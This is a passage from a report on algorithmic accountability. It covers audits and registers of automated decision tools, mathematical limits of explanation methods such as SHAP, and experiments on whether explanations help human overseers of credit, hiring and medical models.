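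The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the right agency, DLA Piper reports. In one case, the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

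Complaints would probably be rare even with a working helpline. On its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the agency invites people to report an employer that used a tool without the required audit. But a candidate who never received a notice may not know that the employer used a tool.

The agency had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as audit quality and auditors' independence. This is the best evidence that enforcement was weak, because both reviews covered the same companies. It doesn't cover employers that published no audit, since the agency had taken its 32 names from lists of companies that had published one.

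Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the agency no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the agency could look for violations itself but rarely did. The agency replied that it lacked resources and that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations and part of another. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations nobody had reported. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells these bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings matches DLA Piper's.

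The agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and says the mayor has given the agency more staff, money and technical capacity. These changes should help the agency catch poor audits. To find employers that have wrongly exempted themselves, it would also have to ask employers how they use their tools.

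### Public registers in Britain and the Netherlands

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which public bodies describe a tool's purpose, data, role in decisions and risks. The government said in February 2024 that central departments would have to use it. The requirement covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that interact directly with the public.

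In November 2024, the *Guardian* reported that no department had registered a system since that announcement. The register had grown to 33 records by January 2025, according to the parliamentary Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025). Nobody knows how many records it should have held. In a 2023 National Audit Office survey, 32 of 87 public bodies said they were using AI, but some of those tools would not have needed a record, and the standard also covers simpler algorithms.

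One system missing from the register was a machine-learning model that Britain's welfare department used to flag possible fraud in requests for advance benefit payments. The department's own analysis found that the model's results differed between groups of claimants. The public learned of this in December 2024 through a freedom of information request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The register failed here mainly for lack of enforcement, since the requirement is government policy and carries no fine. A department must also judge whether a tool's influence is "significant", much as a New York employer does.

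The Dutch register opened in December 2022, and its completeness is easier to estimate because the Netherlands Court of Audit counted the systems separately. *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) lists 433 AI systems reported by 70 government organisations, only 5% of which were in the register. Many of the 433 were still experiments, and others probably had too little effect on people to need an entry. The organisations reported their own systems, so the count could also have missed some that they didn't recognise as AI.

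New York City keeps a similar list of its own agencies' tools. A city spokesperson told City & State (2026) that this year's edition documented a record number of tools. The city relies on agencies to report their own tools, so the increase may reflect better reporting or more tools.

Even a complete register would contain only what each organisation wrote about itself. For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit used its legal powers to examine the algorithms directly. Three of the nine met all its basic requirements, which covered matters such as governance, data quality and privacy. The other six had faults that an outsider could not have found from a register entry. The nine were hand-picked, so the results can't be used to estimate how common such faults are across the whole government.

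### What companies send when people ask

Access requests let researchers see the explanations that companies send to individuals. Dexe, Ledendal and Franke (2020), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance*, had customers ask seven Swedish insurers how they set home insurance premiums. Together, the insurers held at least 90% of the market. Some replies listed the factors that affected the price, while others gave examples or described the logic. At least three replies probably missed the GDPR's deadline.

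Dexe, Franke and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with 26 insurers in five countries for *Explaining automated decision-making*. They again found omissions and suggested that differences between the GDPR's language versions might explain some of them. The EU's top court addressed those differences in 2025, so insurers now have less excuse for reading "meaningful information" narrowly.

A reply that explained little wasn't necessarily unlawful, because an insurer could argue that a home insurance premium doesn't affect people seriously enough for the GDPR right to apply. The researchers could grade the letters but couldn't see the pricing models, so they couldn't tell whether a clear and detailed answer was also true. Their evidence suggests that the scope of the duty is uncertain and that insurers handled requests poorly, but it can't show whether the insurers' explanation methods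 worked.

In Germany, two civil society groups tried to learn more by combining many people's replies. Their OpenSCHUFA project, launched in 2018, asked people to request their records from the credit bureau SCHUFA and donate copies. Journalists analysed more than 2,000 of these and found people with poor scores although SCHUFA held nothing negative about them. The donors were volunteers, not a representative sample, so the project couldn't establish how common this was. It also couldn't reconstruct SCHUFA's scoring formula.

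### The reasons American lenders send

American lenders send refusal letters without being asked, but the letters are private, and outsiders cannot easily collect a fair sample. Most of what is known comes from regulators, who can compare a letter with the lender's files.

In a January 2025 special edition of *Supervisory Highlights* on advanced technologies, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described examinations of credit card lenders whose scoring models sometimes used more than a thousand inputs. Examiners told lenders to test and validate their methods for picking the main reasons for refusals. This is a rare case of an outside check covering the interpretability method itself. The bureau didn't name the lenders or say how many it had examined. A lender that hasn't tested its reasons may also still be sending correct ones.

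The reasons given for a decision can also be deliberately false. In 2023, Citibank agreed to pay $25.9 million after the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that it had discriminated against credit card applicants whose surnames suggested Armenian origin. Staff had given some of those applicants false reasons for their refusals. A better explanation method would not have helped, because staff hid the real reason and no model was at fault. Applicants could not have detected this from their refusal letters.

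In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company that used an AI model in its lending decisions. Most of the allegations concerned discrimination and poor testing, but the attorney general also objected to the reasons Earnest gave applicants for refusing them. Poor explanations can therefore still lead to penalties under state law, even though the federal bureau has withdrawn its guidance on AI. Regulators chose which of these settled cases to pursue, so the cases can't show what share of refusal letters is wrong.

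An examination can also clear a lender. After complaints in 2019 that Apple's credit card gave women lower limits than their husbands, New York's financial regulator analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination by the issuing bank, Goldman Sachs, but criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. The bank could account for the decisions people had complained about, but it had not explained them well enough to prevent suspicion of discrimination.

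### How this compares with what firms report

Most of the British financial firms surveyed said they used explainability methods and had firm-wide AI policies, while in New York only 5% of employers posted an audit. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things in different industries, and a company can run SHAP on its models every day without publishing anything.

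Audits and public records both show that organisations know less about systems they buy than about systems they build. Wright and colleagues note that most New York employers that use hiring tools lease them, and that usually neither the employer nor its auditor has access to the underlying model or its training data. Local Law 144 places duties only on the employer, so the supplier, which knows the most about the tool, has no obligations to candidates under the law.

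Self-reports look least reliable where someone has checked them. The New York agency saw no evidence of widespread violations, but the Comptroller found at least 17 potential violations among companies the agency had already reviewed. Nobody has checked the 23 employers that said the law didn't apply to them in the same way. They may well be right, and the city could check by asking which tools they use and how much weight they give each score.

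## What mathematics shows about the limits of explanation methods

Even an auditor with full access to a model would face limits that better enforcement cannot remove. Researchers have proved several theorems about what explanation methods can do, and the limits they found affect whether the reasons in a refusal letter can be both true and useful.

### Two models that agree on nearly every applicant

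Suppose a bank buys reports on each applicant from two credit bureaus. Input x1 is the number of missed payments in the first report, and x2 is the number in the second. The bureaus get their data from the same lenders, so the two numbers are almost always equal. Model A calculates a risk score as 2 × x1, model B as 2 × x2, and model C as x1 + x2. All three give nearly every applicant the same score, so an accuracy test can't distinguish between them.

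If an applicant has missed three payments and the average is one, each model gives a score of 6, compared with an average score of 2. The SHAP values for the two inputs must therefore add up to the difference of 4.

| Model | Calculation | Score | SHAP value of x1 | SHAP value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × x1 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 2 × x2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| C | x1 + x2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

In model A, adding x1 first raises the expected score from 2 to 6, and adding x2 afterwards changes nothing. If x2 is added first, the expected score stays at 2, because the usual method fills in x1 from other people's records as if the inputs were unrelated. Adding x1 then raises it to 6, so x1 gets credit for the full increase of 4 in either order.

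Each explanation is true of its own model. If the first bureau has confused the applicant with someone else, correcting its report would help under model A but have no effect under model B. The choice between A and B, and therefore the reason in the letter, may depend on something arbitrary in training, such as a random number that determines which records the software uses first.

The bank can easily avoid this problem by grouping these two inputs as "missed payments", which gets 4 under every model. Grouping works less well for correlated inputs that mean different things to an applicant, such as income and debt relative to income.

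### Why no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this kind of example into a theorem about rankings of a model's inputs by importance. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one input above another whenever the first has the larger attribution in that model.
- A ranking is stable if it stays the same whichever model training happens to produce.
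- A ranking is complete if it puts every pair of inputs in order, with no ties.

The theorem makes one assumption, called the Rashomon property. For any two inputs in a correlated group, there must be one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. Under that assumption, no ranking can have all three properties.

The proof takes four lines and can be followed using just models A and B. A complete ranking must put either x1 or x2 on top. If x1 is on top, a stable ranking must keep it there for model B. But x2 has the larger attribution in model B, so a faithful ranking must put x2 on top, which is a contradiction. Starting with x2 leads to the same problem with model A. The researchers verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematics.

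The theorem concerns the importance of inputs across a whole dataset. Its argument also applies to a refusal letter sent to one applicant, because it requires only two models that rank that applicant's inputs in opposite orders.

Some common training methods make such reversals likely. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree uses x1, it removes most of the errors that x2 could have corrected, so later trees gain less from using x2. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) presents evidence that this process concentrates SHAP values on arbitrary inputs within a correlated group.

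Caraker and colleagues derived a formula for the size of this effect. In their simplified theory, the favoured input gets 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the other, where ρ is the correlation between them, or 5.3 times for a correlation of 0.9. In their simulations, however, the favoured input appeared in only 1.3 to 2.5 times as many splits as the other, depending on the depth of the trees. The formula is a rough guide at best, but the impossibility proof doesn't depend on it.

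### Which cases escape the theorem

The paper's abstract states the result for correlated inputs in general, but the theorem is narrower. Correlation causes trouble only when different models can reverse the order of two inputs, which they won't do if one input clearly matters more. Caraker and colleagues found this in data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much, and no correlated pair of inputs had an unstable order.

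The limit also does not apply when the inputs are uncorrelated, when the training method has a built-in preference for one input over another, or when training always produces the same model. XGBoost, a popular program for gradient boosting, does this if every tree uses all the records and all the inputs. A bank that relies on this still gets a new model, and possibly a new ranking, when it adds another year of repayment data.

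The most important exception for a deployer applies once it has settled on one model. The bank's ranking can then be both faithful and complete, because it has to be faithful only to that model. This is roughly what the law requires. Both Regulation B and the EU's top court require the actual reasons for the decision, but not reasons that would stay the same if the model were retrained, so the theorem does not rule out a truthful refusal letter.

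Retraining the bank's model can change the order of the reasons in its letter, which limits how far an applicant can rely on them. Someone whose letter listed debt first might spend a year paying it down, apply again after the model has been retrained, and find that income now comes first.

Audits for discrimination have the same weakness. Postcode can stand in for race, and it often correlates with income. An auditor who ranks the current model's inputs by importance may correctly find that postcode matters little, but the next version could rely on it heavily, so the auditor would have to repeat the check after each retraining.

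### How often the reasons change

To estimate how common unstable rankings are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a pair of correlated inputs as unstable if at least three of the 20 models ranked the two in a different order from the rest. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair was unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for those with 20 or more. However, a dataset counts towards these figures even if only one pair among hundreds is unstable, and that pair may be too unimportant to appear in any letter.

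A simulation of loan refusals measured something closer to what applicants would notice, which is the main reason given for the refusal. The researchers trained 25 models on 10,000 invented applications, with five correlated kinds of income and three other inputs. Of the 6,602 refused applicants, 43% got a different main reason depending on the model. The most common swap was between salary and bonus. A bank that groups its inputs would describe both as income, so many of these changes would not appear in its refusal letters.

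The paper's results are also less extreme than its leading example. Its introduction describes a hypothetical lender for whose models income is the main reason about half the time and debt relative to income is the main reason the other half. In the paper's synthetic credit data, those two inputs had a correlation of 0.99 but swapped ranks only 8% of the time. Some pairs in real data swapped more often. In a German dataset of 1,000 borrowers, job type and telephone ownership swapped ranks 40% of the time.

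A bank can test its own model by training five versions with different random numbers and comparing the main reasons. If two inputs come out close, the researchers give a formula for how many models it takes to find their true average order with at most a 5% chance of error:

M ≥ 2.71 × σ² ÷ Δ²

Here M is the number of models, Δ is the average gap between the two attributions, and σ is how much that gap varies across models. If σ is twice Δ, the bank needs 11 models. A deployer that bought its model usually can't retrain it, so it would have to ask the supplier to run this test.

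### What averaging over models gives up

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, averages the SHAP values of about 25 separately trained models and reports a tie between two inputs when it can't rank one above the other. In the simulation of loan refusals, it gave every refused applicant a stable main reason.

The average may not be true of the bank's own model. Averaging models A and B gives x1 and x2 a value of 2 each, so a letter based on the average would name both bureaus' reports. If the bank uses model A, that letter is wrong, because model A ignores the second report. Caraker and colleagues suggest that a lender could accurately call income and debt relative to income joint main factors. That describes the range of models the bank might have trained, but one of the two factors may have counted for very little in the model that refused the applicant.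 A bank would be safer taking its reasons from the model it used and treating the average as a warning that those reasons may not last.

Another possible remedy is conditional SHAP, which fills in a missing input with values that fit the person's other data. If x2 is 3, it fills in x1 with values of about 3. In the two-input example, it assigns a contribution of about 2 to each input under all three models, but this wrongly suggests that model A uses a report it ignores.

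Conditional SHAP doesn't fully escape the theorem either. Suppose x1 and x2 had the same average and spread and a straight-line relationship, but their correlation were 0.9 instead of almost 1. If x2 were 3, the expected value of x1 would then be 2.8. Conditional SHAP would give x1 2.2 and x2 1.8 under model A, and the order would reverse under model B. Caraker and colleagues prove that the impossibility applies to conditional SHAP whenever the two inputs have equal causal effects and play symmetrical roles.

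### Whether a reader learns anything from an explanation

A faithful explanation of a single, fixed model can still be useless. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a reader can learn more about a model from an explanation than from the prediction alone.

They picture a reader who is narrowing down a list of models that the bank might be using. The list begins with every model that fits the reader's background knowledge, such as all decision trees. When the applicant learns that her score is 0.62, she can cross out every model that would have scored her differently, which leaves list P. The explanation lets her cross out the models that don't fit it, which leaves a shorter list E. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough random sample S of other people,

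Pr(E allows fewer sets of predictions for S than P does) > 0

An informative explanation must have some chance of ruling out a way the model might have treated the people in the sample. If the explanation is uninformative, every set of predictions that was possible before the applicant read it is still possible afterwards, however many people the sample contains. This matters to her because, if she had less debt, the model would treat her as one of those other people.

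An explanation that just repeats the score shows why faithfulness isn't enough. It matches the model perfectly, and the reader learns nothing from it.

SHAP values are provably uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average prediction and on predictions for records that share at least one exact value with hers. A deep enough tree can put each of the other people in a tiny, separate region and give them any score, without changing the predictions that her SHAP values depend on. Two trees can therefore give her the same score and the same SHAP values, yet disagree about everyone else in the sample. Limiting the depth prevents this. A tree with ten levels has at most 1,024 regions, so it can't score 2,000 people independently, and SHAP values become informative.

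Counterfactuals have a similar problem, because an ordinary one shows the outcome for one altered record but nothing about the records around it. A counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest record with a different outcome would be informative for even the most complex models, because the applicant would know that no smaller change would alter the outcome. In practice, the software that searches for counterfactuals can't guarantee this. Collecting more explanations doesn't help with unrestricted models either, because the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations.

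Their theory also covers inputs that are always equal, as in the two-input example. Standard SHAP runs the model on combinations such as x1 = 3 with x2 = 1, which no real applicant has. Models can differ on these combinations and still give every real applicant the same result. SHAP values can therefore be uninformative even for some simple models.

The remedy is to give the reader more information about the model. Suppose the bank in the earlier loan example guarantees that its score never changes by more than 0.01 for each percentage point of income that goes on debt payments. In the bank's counterfactual, the applicant would score 0.76 with debt payments at 20% of income. The applicant can then be sure that 21% would also be low enough if nothing else changed, because the score couldn't fall below the cut-off of 0.75.

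### How far this applies to real models

Günther and colleagues would argue that these results matter even though no bank uses a tree of unlimited depth. The bank's model has some limit on its complexity, but the applicant doesn't know that limit and can't draw safe conclusions without it. The researchers also show a random forest whose predictions change as soon as the record moves slightly away from the counterfactual. Their argument is a good one for applicants, but it has less force for the bank's engineers, who can look up the size of the model and test it on as many records as they like.

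The main proofs also assume that inputs are measured so finely that two people almost never share an exact value, but many credit inputs are counts or categories. The researchers prove that SHAP values are informative when a model gives one fixed score to each cell of a regular grid and real cases can fall anywhere on that grid.

The definition also requires certainty, so an explanation could count as uninformative even if it showed that lower debt would very likely lead to approval. Günther and colleagues leave a version based on probability to future work. They accept that engineers can use explanation methods as a rough guide when debugging, but are concerned about high-risk decisions, where people expect explanations they can rely on.

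An organisation with an interest in the outcome can also distort its explanations, but these theorems hold even when everyone involved is honest.

### When methods disagree about the same model

A bank that runs two explanation methods on one model will often get two different sets of reasons. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on eight models and four datasets and found that they often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% said they came across such disagreements in their daily work, and none seemed to have a principled way to resolve them.

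Credit models show the same pattern. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple model around one case. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs. They put 20 of the 28 pairs among those eight in the same order, which could be due to chance. Owning a home ranked first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP. These rankings were for the whole model, so they don't show how often the methods would disagree about the main reason for a decision on one applicant.

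Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. LIME estimates how fast the score changes near the applicant, while SHAP compares the applicant with the average. In model A, LIME should give x1 a slope of 2 for every applicant. The SHAP value of x1 is 0 for someone with one missed payment, the average number, and 4 for someone with three, and all of these figures are correct.

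*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found signs of this difference in an experiment that grouped people's ages into bands. When the grouping changed a prediction, the SHAP value for age tended to change too (correlations of 0.42 to 0.76). For LIME, the correlation was about 0.10. LIME's results also varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's when the researchers repeated the calculation for the same person, so noise may explain part of the gap.

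Disagreement alone therefore doesn't prove that either method is wrong, but, like the choice of baseline, it lets a bank pick the answer it prefers. In a credit case study in *XALIGN* (2026), the methods agreed that having no checking account mattered, but two ways of calculating SHAP values didn't fully agree on the effect of age. The paper recommends showing such disagreement to users as uncertainty. This suits a loan officer better than a refusal letter, which has to state definite reasons. A bank could at least look more closely at any reason that only one method supports.

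### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues proposed explanation cards in 2026 to supply the information that an explanation alone lacks. A card is a short text or chart that accompanies an explanation and sets out what the reader can and can't conclude from it. The provider has to work this out, so the reader doesn't need to be an expert.

In the first example, a 32-year-old loan applicant earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her the loan and tells her to increase the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that being two years older won't change the answer. She may also assume that the same advice works for people like her. None of these assumptions follows from the counterfactual alone.

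A card would therefore include a region of stability, a range of values around the counterfactual within which the model approves everyone. It might cover balances above $13,000 and ages from 30 to 40. The researchers prove that a counterfactual with such a region is informative, even if the model could be any continuous function, because the applicant can rule out every model that would refuse anyone in the region. A region around her current record also makes the counterfactual informative if the model refuses everyone in it and the same change would get each of them approved. Telling her only that a higher balance never hurts her chances is not enough to make the counterfactual informative.

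The theorem applies no matter how small the region is, so the card must state its size. A region covering balances from $14,000 to $14,001 would technically be informative but hardly help her.

The researchers also wrote a full loan card based on German credit data. It advises a refused applicant without savings to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. The advice holds as long as the savings stay above that amount and the applicant doesn't open a checking account. The card says that housing and other loans make no difference, but that a change of job or number of dependants might. It also says that similar applicants under 26.5 years old get the same refusal and advice.

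A bank could also learn from this card. The age limit shows that the model splits applicants by age, which the bank's lawyers would want to check against discrimination law. The condition about checking accounts is strange advice to give a customer, and might prompt the bank to fix the model.

### Cards for SHAP values

SHAP values are easiest to interpret when the model is additive, meaning each input adds or subtracts its own amount regardless of the others, as in a scorecard. An input's SHAP value then depends on that input alone. Few complex models are additive overall, but some are nearly additive for a group of similar people.

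Günther and colleagues prove a bound on how close. Take a group of similar people and look at those who share the same value of one input. If the SHAP value of that input has an average variance of at most ε among them, and this is true for each of the d inputs, then some additive model matches the real one for the group with

mean squared error ≤ d² × ε

With four inputs and SHAP values that typically vary by 0.01, ε is 0.0001 and the bound is 0.0016, so the typical error in the score is at most 0.04. A loan officer could then read the values almost like a scorecard. With 87 inputs, as in the fraud system described earlier, the same ε allows a typical error of up to 0.87, which is too large for the bound to be useful when scores run from 0 to 1. The real error may be far smaller, and the provider can measure it directly.

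Their sample card is for a doctor who uses a model that predicts heart disease. The card plots the 50 most similar patients' SHAP values for age, and two lines showing the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when age varies. If the lines are far apart, the doctor knows not to read the plot as the effect of age. The bank in the loan example would get a similar warning about debt, whose effect depends on missed payments.

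A card can pass the mathematical test for informativeness and still be of little use. SHAP values become informative if the provider guarantees that they stay within certain limits for similar people, but these limits can be very loose. For an applicant with a score of 0.62 and four inputs, a limit of 0.15 on each SHAP value is enough to make the values informative, yet similar people could still have scores anywhere between 0.02 and 1. The researchers treat informativeness as a minimum requirement.

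### Whether cards would satisfy the AI Act

Günther and colleagues argue that cards could help deployers with Article 86 as well as providers with Article 13. When an affected person asks for an explanation, the deployer could build on the provider's card.

The argument is stronger for Article 13, because a card covers both what an output means and where its explanation stops being reliable. Each card describes one decision, so the provider would have to supply software that produces the cards. The researchers say this software could fill in text templates. Under Article 86, a card covers only part of what the deployer must explain. According to the loan card, an automated system refused the application. If a loan officer had made the final decision, the bank would have to add how much the score counted and might also have to list the other main factors.

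### What remains untested

The loan card comes from a single decision tree, whose region of stability is easy to find. The software follows the applicant's path through the tree and collects the limits at each split. But people can often read a single tree of moderate size directly, so a card is least necessary for this kind of model. A model with hundreds of trees divides applicants into far more regions, and the researchers haven't shown that useful regions of stability exist for real credit models of that kind. A deployer that can only send records to a supplier's model and receive scores could test a region by sampling, but couldn't guarantee the result.

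A card also describes only the current model. The applicant who plans to save for two years needs the bank to keep that model or to honour the advice after replacing it, and the card doesn't commit the bank to either.

No one has shown that applicants understand the cards. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work, including tests of whether the cards reduce misinterpretation. They cite an earlier experiment in which people found counterfactuals with ranges easier to understand than those with single points, but it didn't test their cards. A refused applicant reading the loan card has to keep track of a recommendation, two conditions, a list of other changes that might matter and a comparison with similar people. The researchers accept that the SHAP card is even more technical and hope someone will develop a simpler one.

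## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

Many experiments have tested how people use explanations. In some, participants act as overseers, whom the EU AI Act expects to interpret a system's output and override it when it is wrong. In others, they act as refused applicants. In TechDispatch (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor examines the assumption that explainable AI improves human oversight.

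### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory system

In a 2024 study led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers had 528 members of the public play the applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals then made twelve choices, each between two applicants, and earned more if the people they chose performed well. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from a model that used both. That model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent,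 Germans.

The researchers told the professionals that relying on this model might lead them to discriminate. The screen also made the bias visible by grading each characteristic separately, for example with two plus signs for a man and two minus signs for a woman.

Professionals without AI tended to favour women. Those who used the fair model showed no gender preference, and those who used the discriminatory model favoured men. The discriminatory model also made professionals less likely to choose Italians. It had these effects even though they often didn't follow its advice. They followed the two models equally often, but even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice.

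Both AI groups saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether explanations reduced or increased the discrimination. But professionals can see a bias on the screen and still let it influence their choices. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals described their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A loan officer who learns from an explanation that gender lowered a score may need an instruction to disregard that score.

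### Clinicians shown biased predictions

Regulators had called for explanations as a way to limit the harm from a model's errors. In a trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, a University of Michigan team tested whether explanations worked, separating their effect from that of the predictions. The team asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician judged two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions, three of which came from a systematically biased model. Half of the clinicians also saw images meant to explain the predictions.

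Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. The explanations appeared to recover about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the biased model, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error ranged from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate benefit.

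Sarah Jabbour, the trial's first author, blamed how hard the explanations were to read. She said in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

A smaller study found a similar result. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when the software also highlighted parts of the scan. Adding the highlights did not improve accuracy significantly over predictions alone. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%), including this one, as having a low risk of bias, so most of the medical literature on explanations is too weak to show whether they help.

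### Averages over hundreds of experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences between these conditions as Hedges' g, the gap between two average results divided by the typical spread of individual results. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

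People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. In one set of experiments, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When the task was identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. This complicates oversight of credit models, because a bank is most likely to buy a model for a task that the model does better than the bank's staff.

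The same team updated the work in October 2026 (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. As before, people with AI did better overall than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35).

The finding on explanations changed in the newer experiments, where AI explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). The researchers call this exploratory, since they tested many characteristics without correcting for multiple tests, and studies that included explanations may have differed in other ways. They also left out simple predictive models, so the result may not apply to a credit score with SHAP values. A larger gain over people working alone also doesn't mean that people caught more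 of the AI's mistakes.

These averages also matter for California's exemption for systems whose output a trained person analyses. If people using a system often make worse decisions than the system would alone, applicants may get little in return for that exemption. However, the experiments mostly measured accuracy, and a person may also be there to show mercy or take responsibility.

### How explanations can raise trust in wrong outputs

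Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output or leaving a decision to a system that shouldn't make it. An explanation can increase over-reliance and still improve the average result.

Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice that is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a loan officer follows it 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. The officer decides correctly in 62 cases, 56 by following good advice and 6 by rejecting bad advice. If explanations make the advice more persuasive and the officer follows it 80% of the time, correct decisions rise to 68, but the officer catches only 4 of the model's 20 errors instead of 6. In an experiment that measured only the accuracy of decisions, the explanations would appear to help, even though oversight had got worse.

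In a November 2026 experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised the share of cases in which participants rightly followed or rightly overrode the AI's advice. The gain was 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and 3.8 when it broke its advice down by type of data. But explanations changed people's willingness to follow the AI by a similar amount whether it was right or wrong (the difference was not statistically significant), and the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell good advice from bad. The experiment also found no measurable drop in justified overrides, so the harm in the loan officer example is a risk but does not always happen.

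One cause is that people often judge an explanation by how it sounds. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people reading long written explanations believed the plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic. Another is that many explanations give readers little to check. A loan officer who reads that three missed payments lowered a score can look up the payments but can't tell whether the model gave them too much weight.

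Explanations can also draw attention away from a system's bias. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) had participants act as hiring managers and choose between pairs of candidates, with recommendations from a supposed AI that favoured one gender. Some participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, such as that the AI would have recommended the other candidate if they had been better educated. These explanations never mentioned gender, which had driven the recommendation. When candidates had comparable qualifications, participants followed the AI 70% of the time, and only 8 of 294 noticed the bias.

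When participants later chose without AI, those who had seen no explanations leaned towards the gender the AI had favoured, while those who had seen explanations leaned the other way. The explanations therefore changed people's behaviour in a way nobody had intended, even though almost nobody had detected the bias. Because the explanations were deliberately unfaithful, the experiment is better evidence about misleading explanations than honest ones. An employer can also produce misleading explanations by hiding the real reason for a decision.

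Some evidence is more encouraging. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. In tasks where both they and the AI were initially wrong, seeing the AI's explanation led them to the right answer. A visibly poor explanation can make a reader reconsider. Other studies with positive results tested only correct advice, so they can't show whether explanations also help when the AI is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges this limit.

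### Designs that reduce over-reliance

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two main ways to reduce over-reliance. One tries to help people understand how reliable the system is, usually by explaining its outputs. The other makes people consider the evidence themselves. For example, a bank could require a loan officer to record a provisional decision before seeing the score, which researchers call cognitive forcing, or it could have the software list the evidence for and against repayment without recommending anything.

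Showing how confident an AI system is may work better than describing its reasons. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence helped people follow correct advice more and wrong advice less, while written explanations barely changed how much they relied on the AI. But showing confidence made no significant difference across the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, so a bank should test such a display before relying on it. *Adjust for Trust* proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, because a user who already trusts the system needs no more persuading.

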